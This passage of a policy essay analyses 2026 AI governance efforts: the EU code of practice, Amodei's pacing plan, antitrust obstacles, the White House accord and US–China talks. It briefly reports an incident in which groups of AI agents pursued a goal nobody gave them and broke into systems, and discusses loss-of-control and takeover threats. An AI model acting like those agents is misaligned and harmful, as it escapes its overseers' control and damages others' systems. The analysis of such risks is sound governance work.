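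The Commission's AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on three drafts. The AI Office also invited model providers to separate workshops with the experts, because providers would have to apply the code. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that most other participants could do little more than send written comments and submit and vote on questions online. It makes sense to ask providers what is practical, but the workshops also gave them more chances to argue for lighter duties.

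The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies might consider. The final text requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over which of these to address.

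This roughly fits the argument from weight. A catastrophe would harm everyone involved in the drafting, including the providers' own staff, while discrimination mainly harms particular groups. But an equally good explanation for the change may be that several leading developers already had policies on catastrophic risks, so they gave up little by agreeing to assess them.

Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the signatories that the Commission announced in August 2025. xAI's choice is weak evidence that developers agree more easily on avoiding disasters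 than on anything else, though the safety chapter may also have required little of them.

Under the safety chapter, a company must write down in advance how much risk it will accept, and it may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The company proposes the level itself, so one willing to take large risks can set it high. The code also requires tests by outside evaluators, except for models that resemble one already shown to be safe and for companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

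A company that drops the code must still obey the Act and show the Commission how it does so without the code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

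The power to withdraw a model from the European market probably matters more than the fines. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion and would lose €4 billion by delaying a model. Its largest possible fine would be €1.5 billion, so if it cared only about money, it would release the model and pay. But if a fifth of its sales were in Europe, losing that market would cost it up to €10 billion a year in sales.

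But a withdrawal protects Europeans only from harms that depend on the model being available in Europe. If developers lost control of a system in an American data centre and a global catastrophe followed, Europeans would die with everyone else. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident were running an internal OpenAI research model. A system like that could do serious damage before the Commission had much power over it.

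### The developers' calls to slow down

In the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). Parties can agree on an option to slow down more easily than on a slowdown, because they don't yet have to say when they would use it. The employees could not bind their employers. They could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but in the petition they instead asked the American government to act.

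In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed slowing the rate at which developers make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

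His plan has three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
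3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Amodei compares the first step to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported the call to slow down, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop a system from causing harm inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed a variation of the plan within hours.

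*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. It is less clear whether OpenAI has admitted any. The essay outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles, and hopes to formalise them later. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

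Embedded evaluators could learn much more than an outside tester who sees only a finished model. Under the plan, they check and report, but the company still decides what to train and release. They could also provide the monitoring that a joint slowdown needs, but only if they were free to tell rivals or a regulator when a company broke its promise.

Evaluators would also need enough independence to report bad news. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article, claims that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture would have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. This problem would be smaller if all the developers paid into a shared fund for evaluations and a regulator chose the evaluators.

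### Who gains from a common pace

Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. This makes the plan easier to accept, but it leaves in place the parochial goals of protecting those advantages. For example, a developer that is four months ahead keeps that lead if everyone must move at the same speed.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. He doubts that the industry should police itself and thinks the public should stop trusting Amodei with so much power. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would crush new companies and leave the market to a cartel of established ones. Both criticisms are plausible, because a leading company's executives can sincerely fear a catastrophe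 and still prefer the remedy that protects the company's position.

A slowdown isn't less safe just because a company profits from it. In the running example, party 1's profit came from the danger itself. A leading company that profits from slowing down has a reason to support caution, although other companies and their customers may be worse off. The greater danger is that the leader gets to decide what pace is safe. It might choose limits that bind its rivals before they bind it, or relax them as soon as a competitor catches up.

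A rule could give outsiders some protection by limiting how fast developers build more powerful systems while leaving them free to compete on price and service. It could also exempt new companies until their systems approached a dangerous level of power. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals should decide alone where that level is.

### How competition law limits coordination

The second step in Amodei's plan could be illegal in the United States unless the government takes part. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", so a court will not consider whether they did any good. Courts judge other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

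A promise by competing developers to slow down could count as a limit on output, and a court that treated it as a plain restriction on competition would be unlikely to accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was itself harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

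Legal risk therefore depends heavily on an agreement's wording and structure. According to Holland & Knight, a court would treat developers who agree to slow their work together very differently from developers who jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second agreement is legally safer, but it doesn't limit the race. The firm also discusses checkpoints. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. Checkpoints tie the restraint to a danger, but companies that set them together would still face legal risk.

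An earlier proposal shows how hard this problem is to avoid. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that, if one model fails, all the developers pause related work until they have adequate safeguards. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, so the companies don't have to inspect one another, but they still agree to stop together. In another version, the law requires them to stop, so they don't need an agreement with their competitors.

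Existing law gives developers only partial protection when they collaborate. aicentral reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the American competition authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, had proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. That would help a few small companies working together, but a pacing agreement has to cover nearly all the leading developers, whose combined share would be much higher.

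The same article warns that companies can use shared safety standards against competitors, since whoever helps set a threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. Critch and Krueger described this danger of collusion. Competition law guards against it by protecting customers and small companies that have no say in the standards, so a broad exemption would remove one of the few protections they have.

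Amodei asks for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Whatever the motive, competition law is a weak excuse for doing nothing. It applies to agreements, so a company can pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, or admit evaluators without consulting its rivals. Companies can also lawfully ask legislators to slow them all down. A joint slowdown without legislation faces a more serious legal obstacle. Even a public promise to pause if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to an illegal agreement.

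A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid most of these problems. It would also let elected officials decide how fast companies could go, whereas a waiver would leave that decision to the companies. The law would be considerably better for people who face the danger and own no shares in AI companies, even if it took longer to pass.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text lists four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

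- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees everything and receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

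The accord was clearly a response to the break-ins that summer. Its most useful element is the outside auditor, because a company that checks its own work may miss problems or keep quiet about them. But the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. A company could therefore pick a lenient auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might close this gap, but the companies would then be writing the standards for their own audits.

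The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and the president can't force a company to stay. The Associated Press reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

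Nobody outside a company can use the accord to stop a release. If an auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes it, but the accord sets no deadline after which the company must stop. It also does not require an auditor to approve a model before release, so a company that disagrees with its auditor can continue.

The accord added few new commitments for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-known incidents. OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt a release, and Anthropic had promised two weeks earlier to admit evaluators. The accord may have more effect on the other signatories, since an executive who has promised an audit in front of the president may find it embarrassing not to hold one. This pressure is modest, and there is little public evidence so far of what it has changed.

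In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that federal law require leading developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and to engage independent evaluators. According to the company, California and New York law already required some of this disclosure. The accord includes independent evaluation but makes it voluntary. A president who didn't want new rules and companies that preferred promises to law therefore prevailed. Anthropic signed anyway, perhaps because a weak accord could lead to a stronger law. The text allows for its measures to become laws or regulations over time.

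The accord gives no say to the people who would die in a catastrophe but don't run one of these companies or the American government. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign. Nvidia signed, but it sells chips to developers and so has a strong interest in their building more. Its signature might be useful if it agreed to limit sales to developers that ignored safety, but the accord contains no such promise.

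### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They met for seven hours and shared a desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war set off by a computer, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). They reached no concrete agreement and scheduled no further meeting.

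In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held the first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Shortly afterwards, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House also said that they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese accounts still refer to AI.

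In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would give each side a direct channel to warn the other of serious incidents. The two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing this information could make both countries safer even if neither cared about the other's interests.

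But the plans put no limit on either country's AI. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was putting his own country's goal of staying ahead of China before a limit that might have served a shared goal. He may also believe that American leadership is the best protection against disaster. If so, both governments value survival but disagree about how to protect it.

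The next exchange was due by November, and Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, at their third meeting of the year. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the risks and for AI to remain under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account mentioned a pledge of greater cooperation, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether specialists also met to exchange the testing methods that Bessent had described.

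BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more significant result, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This would be progress if the guardrails limited what developers could build or release. But the report doesn't describe them, and neither the Chinese account nor The Straits Times mentions them, so the claim needs better evidence.

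On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected and threatened countermeasures. The 2024 Geneva talks took place on the day the United States announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. China took part both times. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg took its attendance in 2024 as a sign that it had its own concerns about AI. But attending a meeting requires giving up very little, so this is weak evidence of how much China would give up for safety.

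If the AI talks are held within the trade consultations, officials could in principle offer concessions on tariffs and chips in return for restraint, but a quarrel about trade could also end the safety talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The incident channel, at least, should be designed to survive a collapse of the truce, because countries most need warnings when they distrust each other.

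The two governments also disagree about the chip controls. Amodei wants safety cooperation with China while the controls stay in place. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which has many contributors from Chinese companies and institutes, describes export controls as part of a "zero-sum" mindset that weakens cooperation on shared risks. Each position suits the side that takes it. The controls help the United States keep its lead, which gives it more time to be careful but less reason to offer China anything. Lifting them might persuade China to cooperate, but it would also help China build the systems that both governments say they fear.

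The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, and two governments can act faster than the whole United Nations. But a dialogue between them leaves out every other country, though a global catastrophe would harm them all. The World Internet Conference report proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, with broader representation. However, an American government that won't accept guardrails from China would be unlikely to accept them from a much larger group.

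### Whether safety gained weight

The four arrangements differ most in what happens when a company or government wants to take a risk that others oppose.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word on a risky system | What it costs to leave | Endangered people without a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | The company, but the Commission can intervene in the European market | The company must prove its compliance with the Act another way | People outside the EU |
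| Calls for pacing | Each company | Some reputation | Nearly everyone outside the companies |
| White House accord | Each company | Some reputation, and perhaps the president's goodwill | Nearly everyone outside the companies and the American government |
| US–China dialogue | Each government, over its own developers | The loss of warnings and shared test methods | People in every other country |

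Safety gained the most weight in Europe. The Commission answers to people who would suffer in a catastrophe but receive little of the developers' profits, so it resembles the foreign government in the opening example. It has power over developers because they want access to European customers and can lose it by breaking the Act. That power is weakest over a system used only inside an American laboratory, and the providers' privileged access to the drafting may have lightened their duties.

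The calls for pacing put safety higher on the agenda, and embedded evaluators are a real change in Anthropic's conduct. Neither has yet shifted any influence from the companies to the public. The White House accord probably added less, because the American government had the authority to propose binding limits but chose to leave the decisions to the developers. In the talks with China, both governments acknowledged a shared danger, but each kept full control over how much risk to accept.

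The powerful parties were much more willing to share information than control. Information can correct a misjudgement, but it does little to restrain a company or government that understands the danger and accepts it for profit or national advantage. A clearer sign that safety was being given higher priority would be an outsider holding back a system against its developer's wishes, unlike the 2026 halts, which the companies imposed themselves.
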